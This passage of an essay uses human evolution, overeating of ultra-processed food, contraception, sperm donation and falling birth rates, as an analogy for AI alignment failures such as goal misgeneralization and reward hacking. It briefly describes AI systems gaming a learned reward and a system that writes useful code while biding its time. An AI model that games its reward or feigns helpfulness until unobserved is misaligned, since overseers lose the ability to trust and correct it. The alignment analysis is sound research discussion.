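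The best-known trial was reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital research ward for 28 days. They ate ultra-processed food (industrial formulations made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives) for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two, in random order. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they liked. Participants ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed one.

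The details of this study don't strongly support the idea that manufacturers have built a supernormal stimulus. Participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant and ate about the same amount of sugar on each, 93 grams a day on the ultra-processed diet and 97 on the unprocessed one. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kilocalories a minute. The solid food in those meals also had about 85 per cent more energy per gram, although the diets were matched in overall energy density because the ultra-processed one included drinks with added fibre. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* therefore proposes energy density and eating speed as the explanation, rather than unusual tastiness.

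Hall and colleagues also suggest that people may have kept eating on the ultra-processed diet until they had enough protein. That diet had slightly less protein per calorie, and people ate almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. The team calculated that this could explain at most about half of the difference in calorie intake. If this explanation is right, part of the overeating came from normal appetite regulation responding to unusual food. The trial was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

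Participants also showed signs of adjusting. Their intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, though in the final week of each diet they still ate 459 kilocalories a day more on it than on the unprocessed diet. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reanalysed the trial's meals and argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich food. Another reanalysis, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (2026), attributes the lower intake on whole foods to a human "nutritional intelligence". That term overstates an ability that left intake on the two diets 500 kilocalories a day apart, but both reanalyses conflict with the idea that people simply eat according to taste.

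Later trials have found smaller effects under other conditions. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), 55 overweight or obese adults in England received two eight-week diets that both followed the national guidelines. They lost about 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and about 1 per cent on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial by Preston and others in which 43 young men spent three weeks on each kind of diet at home. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets. They lost weight on the minimally processed diet, but their weight did not change significantly on the ultra-processed one. The researchers did not objectively check what the men ate.

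Hall has since run a second trial to find out what drove the first result. He told CSPI, an American consumer group, that he suspected two causes: energy density and "hyperpalatable" foods, which have combinations such as fat with sugar or fat with salt. The trial enrolled 66 people and ended in August 2025, according to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*. It tested an unprocessed diet and three ultra-processed ones: one high in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods, one low in both, and one high in energy density but low in hyperpalatable foods. Comparing the two energy-dense ultra-processed diets would show what exaggerated flavour adds when density is already high, which is the question relevant to supernormal stimuli.

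So far, the human evidence supports the claim that modern food can lead people to eat more than they need, even when they don't find it especially delicious, and that the effect depends heavily on what else is in the diet. The evidence does not show that sweetness overrides everything else that controls appetite.

### Pope's argument that nothing misgeneralized

Yudkowsky cited ice cream on a podcast as a case of values going astray once surroundings changed. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagreed in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks people explain ice cream badly because they skip the mechanism. When someone eats ice cream, their reward circuits respond and they become more inclined to eat it again, which is what reward is supposed to do. Pope sees no misgeneralization in this, because anyone who looked at which actions had brought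 reward could have predicted the preference.

In the discussion below the post, Pope distinguished the ice cream case from the failures that worry him. Those involve behaviour that training never rewarded, as when a system picks up a spurious pattern from its data, or behaves well in training and badly afterwards. An AI that went wrong the way ice cream eaters do would have to behave badly during training and be rewarded for it. His lesson for developers was therefore "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

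If a person's lifetime is treated as the training process, Pope is right about the label, because Ngo's test places the fault in the reward. Pope's mechanism also explains the mice. A mouse drinks the sweetener, gets more from the other bottle over the following day, and switches to that bottle. Some generalization happens before the first taste, when a person who likes other sweet foods guesses that ice cream will be good, but that guess is correct when judged by *R*.

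One commenter supplied a case that would count as misgeneralization even for Pope. Someone might conclude from ice cream that licking cold things is pleasant and then lick a metal pole in winter, which the reward circuits never rewarded. But the commenter's main point was that the ice cream example had always been about people and evolution, and the taste for ice cream departs from fitness whatever the reward circuits do. Pope answered that evolution's "intent" is irrelevant to developers, who, unlike evolution, can choose both the data and the reward for each action. He also objected that a modern child is a fresh learner, not an ancestral one moved to a new environment. These are reasons to compare behaviour with the reward circuits rather than with fitness, but the taste for ice cream is still a departure from fitness.

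Another commenter raised a more awkward objection for Pope while accepting his account of the mechanism. The commenter agreed that an agent doing what it is rewarded for has no inner alignment problem, but said it seems to have an outer one. People setting up training often choose a reward because it is simple, and the system learns whatever that reward reinforces. The commenter asked whether Pope was proposing to use the true reward function. Pope replied that he wasn't proposing anything, only arguing that the example doesn't illustrate a failure of reinforcement learning that matters for alignment.

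The second half of that claim is hard to accept. Ice cream may teach nothing new about rewarding the wrong thing, but this old and well-understood mistake is still not rare. Skalse and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect it wherever the reward differs from the purpose and the learner can choose freely among policies. Pope concedes that withholding reward from bad actions is not easy, because modern methods often use learned reward functions whose exact shape their creators do not know.

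### Recognising a bad action in time

To follow Pope's advice, a person or program must identify the bad action before it is rewarded. One critic in the discussion asked what system in the ice cream story detects the mistake and overrides the reward, and how that system was trained. For sweeteners, the gut sensor, which natural selection shaped, comes close to being that system. It distinguishes acesulfame K from sugar, but it doesn't distinguish MDG from sugar. Similarly, when developers add a check after finding an exploit, they close one gap, but the new check will have gaps of its own.

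Some harms appear only when many actions are added together. The extra 500 kilocalories a day in Hall's trial were spread across breakfast (144), lunch (248) and dinner (108), and no single meal was plainly a mistake. Asking the participants would not have helped much, since their ratings of pleasantness, hunger and fullness did not differ significantly between the diets. To find the problem, the researchers had to keep 20 people on a ward for four weeks, weigh their leftovers and compare how much each person ate on different diets. A judge who scores an AI's outputs one at a time has no such comparison, and could approve every output even if together they did harm.

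Other bad actions will not occur in training. Natural selection could not adjust the human reward for sweetness in response to ice cream before anyone had made ice cream. Developers can choose their training data, but only from situations they can find or imagine. If the system keeps learning after release, its reward will score actions that no developer has seen. As one commenter put it, "We are choosing the reward mechanism, not the reward," and in that respect developers are in the same position as evolution.

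Another commenter suggested not letting the system learn while in use. Developers would instead record every event that the system failed to predict, use the records to improve a simulator, and retrain the system there in batches, with code that rewards what they intended. This would give people time to examine a new temptation before training strengthened it. In the meantime, the system could still act badly because of what it had already learned, and developers would still face the hardest part, which is writing a score that captures their intention in the new situation.

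Still, Pope's advice has some practical use, because developers can revise a reward much faster than evolution can. Selection takes generations to change an innate taste, and the population suffers the harm in the meantime. If a company notices that it is rewarding its system for something harmful, and the harm is reversible, it can change the reward before the next training run. The ice cream example is therefore a better warning about rewards that are set in advance and left alone than about rewards that people keep inspecting and repairing.

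The failure is also mild. One participant in the discussion remarked that people do not eat ice cream until they die, and that this may be harder to predict than the overeating. This is partly because sweetness was never the only influence on eating. Hunger changes how good food tastes, fullness ends meals, the gut sends the brain signals about what was eaten, and people make plans about their weight. An AI system trained on a single score has no equivalent restraints unless its developers build them or it happens to learn them.

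## Contraception and the goals of people who use it

A couple who use a condom get the result they planned, whereas someone who overeats usually gets a result they did not want. We can therefore learn about people's goals from their use of contraception in a way that we cannot from overeating, but only if we know what they were trying to do, because people use contraception for quite different reasons.

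### The condom on both readings

If we treat selection as training, the signal is fitness, *F*, and contraception looks like goal misgeneralization. Selection favoured the desire for sex only because people with that desire left more descendants, so the feedback accurately reflected fitness. Contraception then let people have sex without conceiving, and they went on wanting sex. They pursue it as competently as before and can still have children, which is enough to meet Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization.

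The lifetime-as-training reading replaces *F* with brain reward, *R*. *Thou Art Godshatter* observed that the brain produces sexual pleasure whether or not conception is possible. Sex with a condom can therefore produce about as much *R* as sex without one while contributing nothing to *F*. A condom resembles sucralose, which provides sweetness without calories. But mice soon learn to prefer sugar to a sweetener because the gut detects the difference, whereas no comparable signal seems to lower the reward for sex when no pregnancy follows.

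Reward hacking explains only part of the behaviour, though. Extra sugar makes food more rewarding, but a condom removes a consequence of sex without making sex more rewarding. A contraceptive pill gives no pleasure. People take it every day because they have a plan, so the learned goal, *G*, explains much of the behaviour.

### Reasons for not conceiving

A woman might take the same pill at twenty because she wants a boyfriend but not a baby, at thirty to space out her children, and at forty because she can support two children but not three. Her sister might take it all those years because she never wants children.

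| Main motive | Effect on *F* | Selection as training | Lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex without a child for now | Depends on whether children come later | Goal misgeneralization if fitness suffers | Partly reward hacking |
| Spacing births | May rise | No failure if it rises | No failure if it rises |
| Providing for existing children | Rises only if a smaller family leaves more descendants | Goal misgeneralization if it falls | Little sign of reward hacking |
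| Wanting no children | Usually falls | Goal misgeneralization | Depends on how rewarding parenthood would have been |

Writers on AI usually have the pleasure motive in mind. An online entry on *evolutionary psychology* describes a man who uses a condom because he wants "just the dopamine-noradrenaline rush of sex". This treats *R* and *G* as the same thing. The man may never have thought about dopamine. He wants sex, or company, or to feel attractive, and he learned to want these things partly through brain reward. If he later has four children, using a condom that night may not have reduced his fitness.

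Spacing births can raise fitness by increasing the number of children who survive. Suppose a mother who gives birth every two years has eight children, of whom three survive, while a mother who waits four years between births has five, of whom four survive. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, therefore distinguished between using contraception to allocate reproduction well and using it to forgo reproduction. They thought that large numbers of people do forgo reproduction, and that this rules out many theories of how the mind makes decisions. Contraceptive use alone would not rule out those theories, because people could be using it to space births.

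Parents who stop at two children so that they can pay for a good education may be reasoning much like the mother who spaces her births, but in a country where nearly all children survive anyway. They may care about how many descendants they eventually have, or about the welfare of the children they have. Rob Bensinger suggested a way to tell in the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), an essay Soares posted as So8res. Suppose that having many poor children with few options would leave more descendants. A parent who cared only about fitness would be strongly tempted by this plan, and revulsion would be a very strange reaction. Most parents probably would be revolted, which suggests that they care about the children themselves.

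Some parents may also misjudge how many children they can support. Tooby and Cosmides thought it a promising hypothesis that prosperous but isolated women in industrial societies feel poorer than "poor" women who live among relatives. On this account, the mechanism that judges resources gives too little weight to money and relies on the size of the local family network, which was a good guide in ancestral conditions. A woman could then want the same thing her ancestors wanted, a child when she has enough support, and still have fewer children than she could raise. The cause would be a mistake about her circumstances, not a wrong goal or an exploited reward.

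Lifelong childlessness is the clearest departure from *F*, but it is hard to classify under *R*. Ngo's test depends on how the reward signal scored a behaviour, and a person who never has a child never receives the rewards of raising one. If those rewards would have been very large, declining them resembles refusing an addictive drug, except that refusing the drug usually helps fitness. If parenthood would mostly have brought sleepless nights and worry, *R* would favour avoiding it. The classification may well differ between people.

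### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists have a general explanation for this. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors, and according to Tooby and Cosmides, organisms carry out their adaptations and do not aim at fitness. Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, titled after a sentence of theirs, compares an organism to a toaster. The designer meant it to make toast, but the toaster doesn't contain the designer's intelligence and won't reshape itself if someone puts in a whole loaf.

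Aversion to incest shows how an adaptation can work without reference to its function. Siblings who have children together risk passing on harmful genes. People cannot see relatedness directly, but for most of human history the children someone grew up with were often siblings. Tooby and Cosmides describe a mechanism that seems to use this cue, in which close contact in the first years of life dampens sexual interest later. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The mechanism worked as it always had, even though avoiding these partners did not prevent inbreeding.

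Any decision rule needs cues of this kind, because nobody can observe an action's eventual effect on fitness at the time of acting. Tooby and Cosmides went further and argued that an all-purpose fitness maximiser is impossible in principle. Such a rule would have to maximise fitness in every possible environment, but a cue that predicts one outcome in one environment predicts a different outcome in another. The rule therefore could not rely on any cue, and without cues it could only choose at random. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, agreed, and compared such a mind to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win".

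This argument works against an innate rule for every conceivable environment, but it doesn't rule out an explicit goal combined with separate methods for pursuing it. A real chess program can contain a definition of winning alongside much more machinery for choosing moves. Likewise, a modern adult could read a biology textbook, adopt the goal of spreading their genes, and use ordinary reasoning to pursue it. In reply to a similar suggestion, Tooby and Cosmides argued that planning depends on goals, and that people recognise those goals by cues that were linked to fitness in the past. That makes it unlikely that anyone would spontaneously adopt fitness as a goal, but not impossible.

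Ancestral people could not have valued genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Quintin Pope argued in the discussion of Soares's essay that this by itself explains why modern people don't value fitness. Selection could change the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, but it could not set values directly. No variation in the circuitry could have made people value a concept they lacked, so selection had no such variation to favor. Pope thought it would be an enormous coincidence if circuitry that had evolved around other concepts made people value fitness once they learned of it. He compared this to steering a plane to a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

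Another participant, James Payor, replied that ancestral people had some sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was, and that he values some of these things himself. Pope agreed that such ideas existed but said they were not the same as fitness. He added that people are more likely to value them than fitness. Selection could favour caring about one's family because people could recognise their families.

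### Soares and the unused sperm banks

Soares argues in the essay that people trade fitness off against other things they value, even now that they understand what fitness is. He tests this claim with imaginary offers. In one, someone proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that better serves the same functions, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and to compensate exactly for any loss of attractiveness to mates. In another, someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would spread your genes most effectively. Soares expects his readers to find the second offer abhorrent, though a being that cared only about fitness should consider it close to the best it could ever receive.

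One commenter objected that a refusal proves little, because a fitness maximiser would refuse too. In present-day society, agreeing to such things would make a person look strange and probably harm their chances of having children. Another commenter pointed out that readers can still consult their own feelings in private, but evidence from behaviour avoids the problem.

A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* called sperm donation a more telling example than condoms. A man can father hundreds of children through British clinics, or through private arrangements made online, for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two children, if any, so by this estimate they pass up a gain in fitness of more than 10,000 per cent. For comparison, the commenter put the advantage of the gene variants that let adults digest milk at about 5 per cent, and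 those variants are among the most strongly favoured in human evolution. A man who persuaded his brother to donate would also increase his own fitness, because a niece or nephew carries on average half as many of his genes as his own child does.

Having many children through sperm donation is harder than this makes it sound. Another participant in the debate estimated that sperm banks accept 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and noted that customers pass over many of the men who get in. Donors also have to abstain from orgasm between regular donations, which makes it harder to find a partner. But even a 5 per cent chance of a hundred children comes to five on average, and a determined man would try to improve his odds. In the discussion of *some humans are fitness maximizers*, a commenter suggested that he would work to meet the criteria or fake them, and donate as often as possible under a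 dozen false identities, but hardly anyone does this.

Most men have never felt drawn to donating sperm, as adaptation execution predicts, and few have considered it and decided against it. Ancestral desires respond to a lover, a pregnancy to watch over and a baby to hold, and donating at a clinic involves none of these. Men's lack of interest is therefore good evidence against a general desire to spread one's genes, but it is little evidence of how much they want children they will know and raise.

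Women have a similar opportunity. Ben Pace suggested that a rich woman could store her eggs and pay surrogates to carry the pregnancies, and that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that society would punish any woman who tried it, and that her children might suffer too. She argued that some people do maximise fitness within their limits, which include their own fears, so someone who knew the best action but was too frightened to take it could still count as an optimiser. She later deprecated an article she had written to develop this view, saying that the discussion had helped her understand the different definitions of an optimiser. Her point about social punishment is reasonable, but her definition is too broad. If every feeling that stops people from pursuing fitness counts as a limit on their options, almost no behaviour could show that they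 were pursuing something else.

### Sotala and the older ways of limiting families

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, disputes the usual story in which evolution gave people a desire for sex, and sex led to children until contraception separated the two. He also denies that selection had fitness as a single target, but his argument about contraception doesn't depend on that claim. A desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because children need years of care to survive and parents who wanted only sex could have neglected them. Sotala therefore lists at least three separate desires: to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. Selection favoured each of these, along with many other desires, and people weigh them against one another according to their circumstances.

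He also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or abandoning infants. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed or abandoned about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, often because the mother was not yet in a settled relationship. Foragers have to carry small children between camps and feed them well into their teens, whereas farmers can put children to work early and tend to have larger families. If ancestral people already adjusted family size to their conditions, a modern couple who do the same with a pill are not doing something new.

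These cases show that people have long wanted fewer children than they could bear, but not that this always reduced their fitness. A forager who could carry only one child might have lost both by trying to keep two, so infanticide may sometimes have left more surviving descendants. In those cases it would have been closer to spacing births than to forgoing them. A wealthy couple who stop at one child rarely gain descendants by doing so. The tendency to weigh whether to raise another child may be just as old in both cases, but the pressures that once made it serve fitness have largely gone.

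The other half of Sotala's argument, that the desire for children has survived, has better support. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them, so most either had them or hoped to. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* similarly points out that many couples who could keep having protected sex indefinitely decide to stop using condoms. Some use in vitro fertilisation, which is expensive and unpleasant and involves no sexual pleasure. People who wanted children only as a by-product of sex would have no reason to do this.

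Fertility treatment and sperm donation suggest that people want children to raise more than they want to spread their genes. Couples will pay heavily for treatment to have one child they can bring up, while men ignore the chance to father a hundred through sperm donation whom they would never meet. Adoptive parents raise children who carry none of their genes. Soares also separates love for children from concern for genes when he asks whether people would stop loving children who gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. He accepts that people care a great deal about their children, and he does not think this conflicts with his claim about fitness.

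### Whether the goal changed

One critic told Sotala that the evolutionary argument had always assumed that evolved desires survive. The argument requires only that desires which once led to reproduction often no longer do so in different surroundings. Sotala agreed with this weaker version. He rejected a stronger one, in which behaviour moves so far from the original goal that it becomes practically unrecognisable. Most parents today would be recognisable to their ancestors, so the evidence favours him on this point.

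Unlike the mouse that likes sugar but knows nothing about nutrition, a couple who use a condom understand that sex can cause pregnancy. They can know this without understanding fitness, and people avoided conception long before anyone had heard of genes. Many people have since learned about fitness too, but it has made little difference to them. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes Soares, who notes that people could now choose food and sex by reasoning about their genes, but that they instead "invent condoms".

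People can also see that larger families are possible. Symons observed that everyone knows of couples with ordinary means who have many children, but few people copy them. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family, yet Tooby and Cosmides remarked that this had drawn little interest from the community's neighbours.

None of this requires a change of goal. The agent in CoinRun ran to the end of the level both before and after the researchers moved the coin, and only the result changed. Symons objected for a similar reason to describing modern behaviour as "off track". Human beings never had a design for maximising fitness, so childlessness does not depart from one in the way that a sixth finger departs from a design that specifies five. Someone who wants sex now and a baby later is pursuing old goals by a new means, as is a mother who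 wants time to recover between births.

Wanting no children at all is harder to describe this way. Sotala would say that such a person is still weighing old desires and has given more weight to the others. That may be true, but almost any ambition counts as old if it is described generally enough. Wanting to be a professor becomes wanting status, and playing computer games becomes wanting company or a sense of skill. The critic who answered Sotala pointed out that general drives such as curiosity and altruism do not prescribe particular actions, so people have to work out how to satisfy them. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people eliminated smallpox, moved by much the same fear of death and concern for others as before. An unchanged desire can therefore lead to behaviour that nobody could have predicted from its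 past.

Even people who understand fitness are indifferent to it, but they learned the concept late. They had already formed their attachments by then, and nothing in their upbringing had rewarded them for pursuing fitness. Pope expects AI systems to differ because they will presumably have some concept of human values while training is still shaping what they pursue. No human has been in that position, because selection had mostly shaped the human brain before anyone understood what it favoured.

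## Low fertility measured by natural selection's own standard

Many people who use contraception have children later, and natural selection depends only on how many descendants they eventually leave. Births are falling in most of the world. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, 131 of the 237 countries and areas in the UN's data were below that level in 2024 and contained 68 per cent of the world's people.

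Fertility in most rich countries is far below replacement level. The European Union's rate fell to 1.34 children per woman in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (Eurostat, *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions*, 2026). Germany's rate was 1.32 in 2025 (Statistisches Bundesamt, *Zusammengefasste Geburtenziffer sinkt im Jahr 2025 auf 1,32 Kinder je Frau*). Australia's was 1.497 (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Births, Australia, 2025*, 2026). Canada's stayed at a record low of 1.26 (Alberga, *StatCan says fertility rate remains at the all-time low*, 2026).

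Global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, according to a 2026 paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick described in IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the global replacement rate nearer 2.20 than the usual 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. The UN's central projection is that fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades.

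### What a birth rate measures

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she went through life at a given year's birth rates for each age, as The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026) explains. It can differ from the number women actually have. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but women born ten years later have them a year later in life. Women born over a ten-year period then spread their births over eleven calendar years, so the rate is about 1.8.

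The average age of Canadian mothers rose at roughly this pace, from 26.7 in 1976 to 31.9 in 2025. Later childbearing might therefore explain a tenth or two of the shortfall in Canada's rate, which is more than 0.8 below replacement. It also makes national trends harder to interpret. Mann (2026) reports in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* that the U.S. birth rate is the lowest ever recorded, but that births to women over 30 are rising.

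Even a perfect count of completed families would not tell us how many children people wanted. If ten couples all want two children, but two couples have only one because they started late and three have a third by accident, the average is 2.1. Better contraception then prevents the accidents but doesn't help the couples who started late, so the average falls to 1.8, although every couple still wants two. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, propose that this combination of fewer accidental births and late starts explains much of the drop in fertility below replacement, particularly among educated people who postpone children until their fertility has declined.

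Survey evidence fits their proposal. Abraham's *Global fertility crisis* reports a United Nations study of 14 countries in which nearly one in five people expected to have no children or fewer than they would like. These people's learned goal, *G*, is closer to fitness, *F*, than their behaviour suggests. Others have the small family they wanted, and a national birth rate combines the two groups.

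### Declines before the pill

Fertility fell long before the contraceptive pill arrived in the 1960s. Kaplan and colleagues date the French decline to the beginning of the nineteenth century, and the decline in most of the rest of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand to between 1880 and 1920. Couples could already limit births by withdrawal, abstinence or late marriage. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three.

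These dates fit poorly with the usual story, which Sotala disputes, that modern contraception separated sex from children. A table in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this story as the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, with modern contraception as the new factor. The pill may have sped up the later declines, and it made small families much easier to achieve. But nineteenth-century couples didn't have modern contraception and had to give something up to have fewer children, which suggests that they wanted smaller families and were not just enjoying sex without its usual result.

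The declines also came as people grew richer. Animals generally reproduce more when food is plentiful, and in many small-scale societies richer people have had more children, although *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that this relationship between wealth and fertility is far from universal. If people wanted to maximise fitness, they should have had more children when they could feed more.

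### Whether small families pay off later

A small family might still leave more descendants in the end if its children did well enough. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity of offspring and their quality, meaning their ability to survive and reproduce. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of this trade-off in church records covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern small families could be adaptive in the same way.

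For a couple with two children to match a couple with six in later generations, each of the two must leave three times as many descendants as each of the six. Where nearly every child survives, better survival can't make up the difference, so people from small families would need to have many more children than people from large ones.

Kaplan and colleagues counted the children and grandchildren of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the 1990s to see which family size produced the most grandchildren. The National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) reports that the largest families, those with more than twelve children, produced the most, although men most commonly had two children. Children from large families earned less but did not have fewer children themselves.

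Counting grandchildren could miss an advantage of small families that appears only in later generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer and used a better sample. They criticised the Albuquerque study for recruiting men opportunistically at service stations. Their data covered 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, with registers of all their descendants up to the end of 2009.

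The researchers measured descendants' social success by school marks, university entry and family income, and their biological success by survival to 16, marriage before 40 and number of children. They also estimated each person's long-term fitness by multiplying each living descendant's expected number of future children by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then adding up the results. A granddaughter who can expect 1.6 more children, for example, adds 0.25 × 1.6, or 0.4.

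People from small families did better socially. Those who grew up in families with one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, were more likely to enter university, and had higher incomes. The advantage was greater when the parents were already well off, and much of it was still visible among great-grandchildren.

Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. People from the largest families had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from the smallest, although more of them died young. Among the people born in the hospital, estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children they had and did not level off even for the largest families. They had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants. This held for people from both richer and poorer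 backgrounds.

Splitting the sample by background matters because hidden differences between families can mask a trade-off. Healthier mothers may have more children and also lose fewer of them, which would make large families look harmless even if an extra child would hurt an average family. *Offspring* gives this as a reason for caution about studies of birth spacing among foragers. Dividing the Swedes by their parents' social position removes only some of these differences, but the rest would have to be very large to reverse such a steep relationship.

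Goodman and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.84 between number of children and estimated fitness. Some of this correlation is expected, because people with more children start with more descendants to count. Better evidence against the theory that small families leave more descendants in the long run is that fitness did not level off as the number of children rose.

The study's measure leaves out help given to relatives, which inclusive fitness would count. But a person would have to help their siblings have two extra children to make up for each child forgone. The study covers one country with a strong welfare state in a period without famine. Money and education might help a family line survive a future catastrophe, and records of recent generations cannot rule that out.

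### Why people have fewer children

Kaplan and colleagues attribute small families to parental psychology that once served fitness. Foragers need years to learn difficult skills such as hunting, so parents who supported their children's learning had higher fitness. Extra food also raised a mother's fertility, because ovulation and pregnancy depend on her fat reserves and energy balance. Parents who tried to produce plenty of food and raise capable children therefore tended to have about the best number of children for their fitness, without aiming for a particular number.

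Money does not affect the body in the same way. Modern parents still want capable children, but they now rely on schooling, which takes longer and has no obvious limit. In 1958, American men who had been to graduate school earned roughly 2.3 times as much as those with only elementary schooling, and by 1990 the ratio was above 3.5. Parents who respond by spending more on each child, and young adults who respond by studying longer, end up with fewer children. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school averaged 2.77 children and those with graduate degrees averaged 1.43. *Offspring* attributes nearly all of education's effect to later marriage and later births. Kaplan and colleagues concede that their data do not definitively test the theory, because they did some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses.

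Economists reach a similar result without appealing to evolutionary history. In their standard model, parents choose how many children to have, how much to spend on each, and how much to keep for everything else. If parents want to spend more on every child, each additional child costs more. Raising children also takes time, and a parent who could earn a high wage gives up more income by staying at home.

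In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), Pérusse compared men's social status with their sexual behaviour and number of children. Status accounted for up to 62 per cent of the variation in potential fertility, which he estimated from how often the men had sex, but it did not correlate with how many children they actually had. A desire for status could have led to more children in the past and still bring more sex today. But the sociologist Rosemary Hopcroft finds that men with more wealth and income have more children, even in societies with very low fertility, so the connection may have weakened rather than disappeared.

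People also learn from those around them how large a family should be. Genes for small families spread poorly because their carriers have few children, but a habit can spread from a teacher, a neighbour or a television programme to other people's children. Cultural transmission can therefore explain how a small-family norm takes over a population even though it reduces the fitness of everyone who adopts it. It explains less well why the norm first appeared.

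These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for people's goals.

| Explanation | What changed | What happened to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in fewer children | Education pays more, and nearly all children survive | Parents still want capable children |
| Cost | A parent's time is worth more elsewhere | It need not have changed |
| Status seeking | Status brings few or no extra children | People still want status |
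| Cultural transmission | People copy smaller families | The desire for children may itself have weakened |

Biologists call it a "mismatch" when a trait that once served fitness no longer does so in new surroundings. The investment and status explanations both describe mismatches. If selection is treated as training, they also describe goal misgeneralization, because people competently pursue wealth, skill or standing for themselves and their children, but this no longer leads to more descendants. Neither explanation requires anyone to exploit a pleasure signal, so low fertility is poor evidence of reward hacking, though brain reward, *R*, may help explain why people want status.

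### Selection after the decline

Low fertility does not stop natural selection, because fitness is relative. If the average person has 1.3 children, the genes of someone who has two become more common even as the population shrinks. Goodman and colleagues cite consistent findings that selection favors having a first child earlier, for both men and women, in modern as well as traditional populations. One American study also found that selection favored lower cholesterol and blood pressure in women.

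In a shrinking population, though, having children earlier can make a family line disappear sooner. Suppose two lines each shrink by a tenth per generation. After a century, a line with 25-year generations has gone through four generations and shrunk to 66 per cent of its original size, while a line with 33-year generations has gone through three and shrunk to 73 per cent.

If the tendency to have many children is partly heritable, selection should eventually raise birth rates. In a population where half the women have one child and half have two, the average is 1.5, and two thirds of the next generation come from two-child families. If daughters always copied their mothers, the average would rise to 1.67. If only a fifth of the difference between families passed to the children, it would rise to 1.53. Real families vary much more in size than this, so the same heritability would produce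 a larger rise.

The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts. The UN's method assumes that once a country's fertility has finished declining, it will settle around a long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, fertility tends to rise after the decline, because people from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children. They concluded that the world's population will probably grow larger than the UN expected.

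This depends on whether the resemblance between parents and children lasts. Children from large families can move to a city, adopt its customs and stay in education. A gene associated with large families under one set of customs may have no effect under another. The global fertility rate has fallen by about one birth per woman since 1990, little more than a generation, which is far faster than selection could have raised it. Selection could reverse the decline if social conditions stayed much the same for centuries, but that is a strong assumption.

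A recovery in fertility would not mean that people had come to care about fitness. In a thought experiment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which motives selection would favour if it continued for a million years among people who understood genetics and could easily avoid having children. One woman might have ten children because she loves babies, another because she wants to spread her genes, and a third because she wants power and heirs will help her keep it. As long as they have the same number of surviving descendants, selection cannot favour one over another.

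New technology could make them behave differently. If a machine could make copies of a person's genes without producing a child, only the second woman would have much reason to use it. If robots became better allies than heirs are, the third might stop having children altogether. The same problem arose in Rohin Shah's quiz about the AI system that wrote useful code, where the programmers' approval was consistent with either a system that wanted to help or one that was biding its time. More selection removes motives that lead to fewer descendants, but it leaves any that lead to the same behaviour.

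### Humans as a success by gene count

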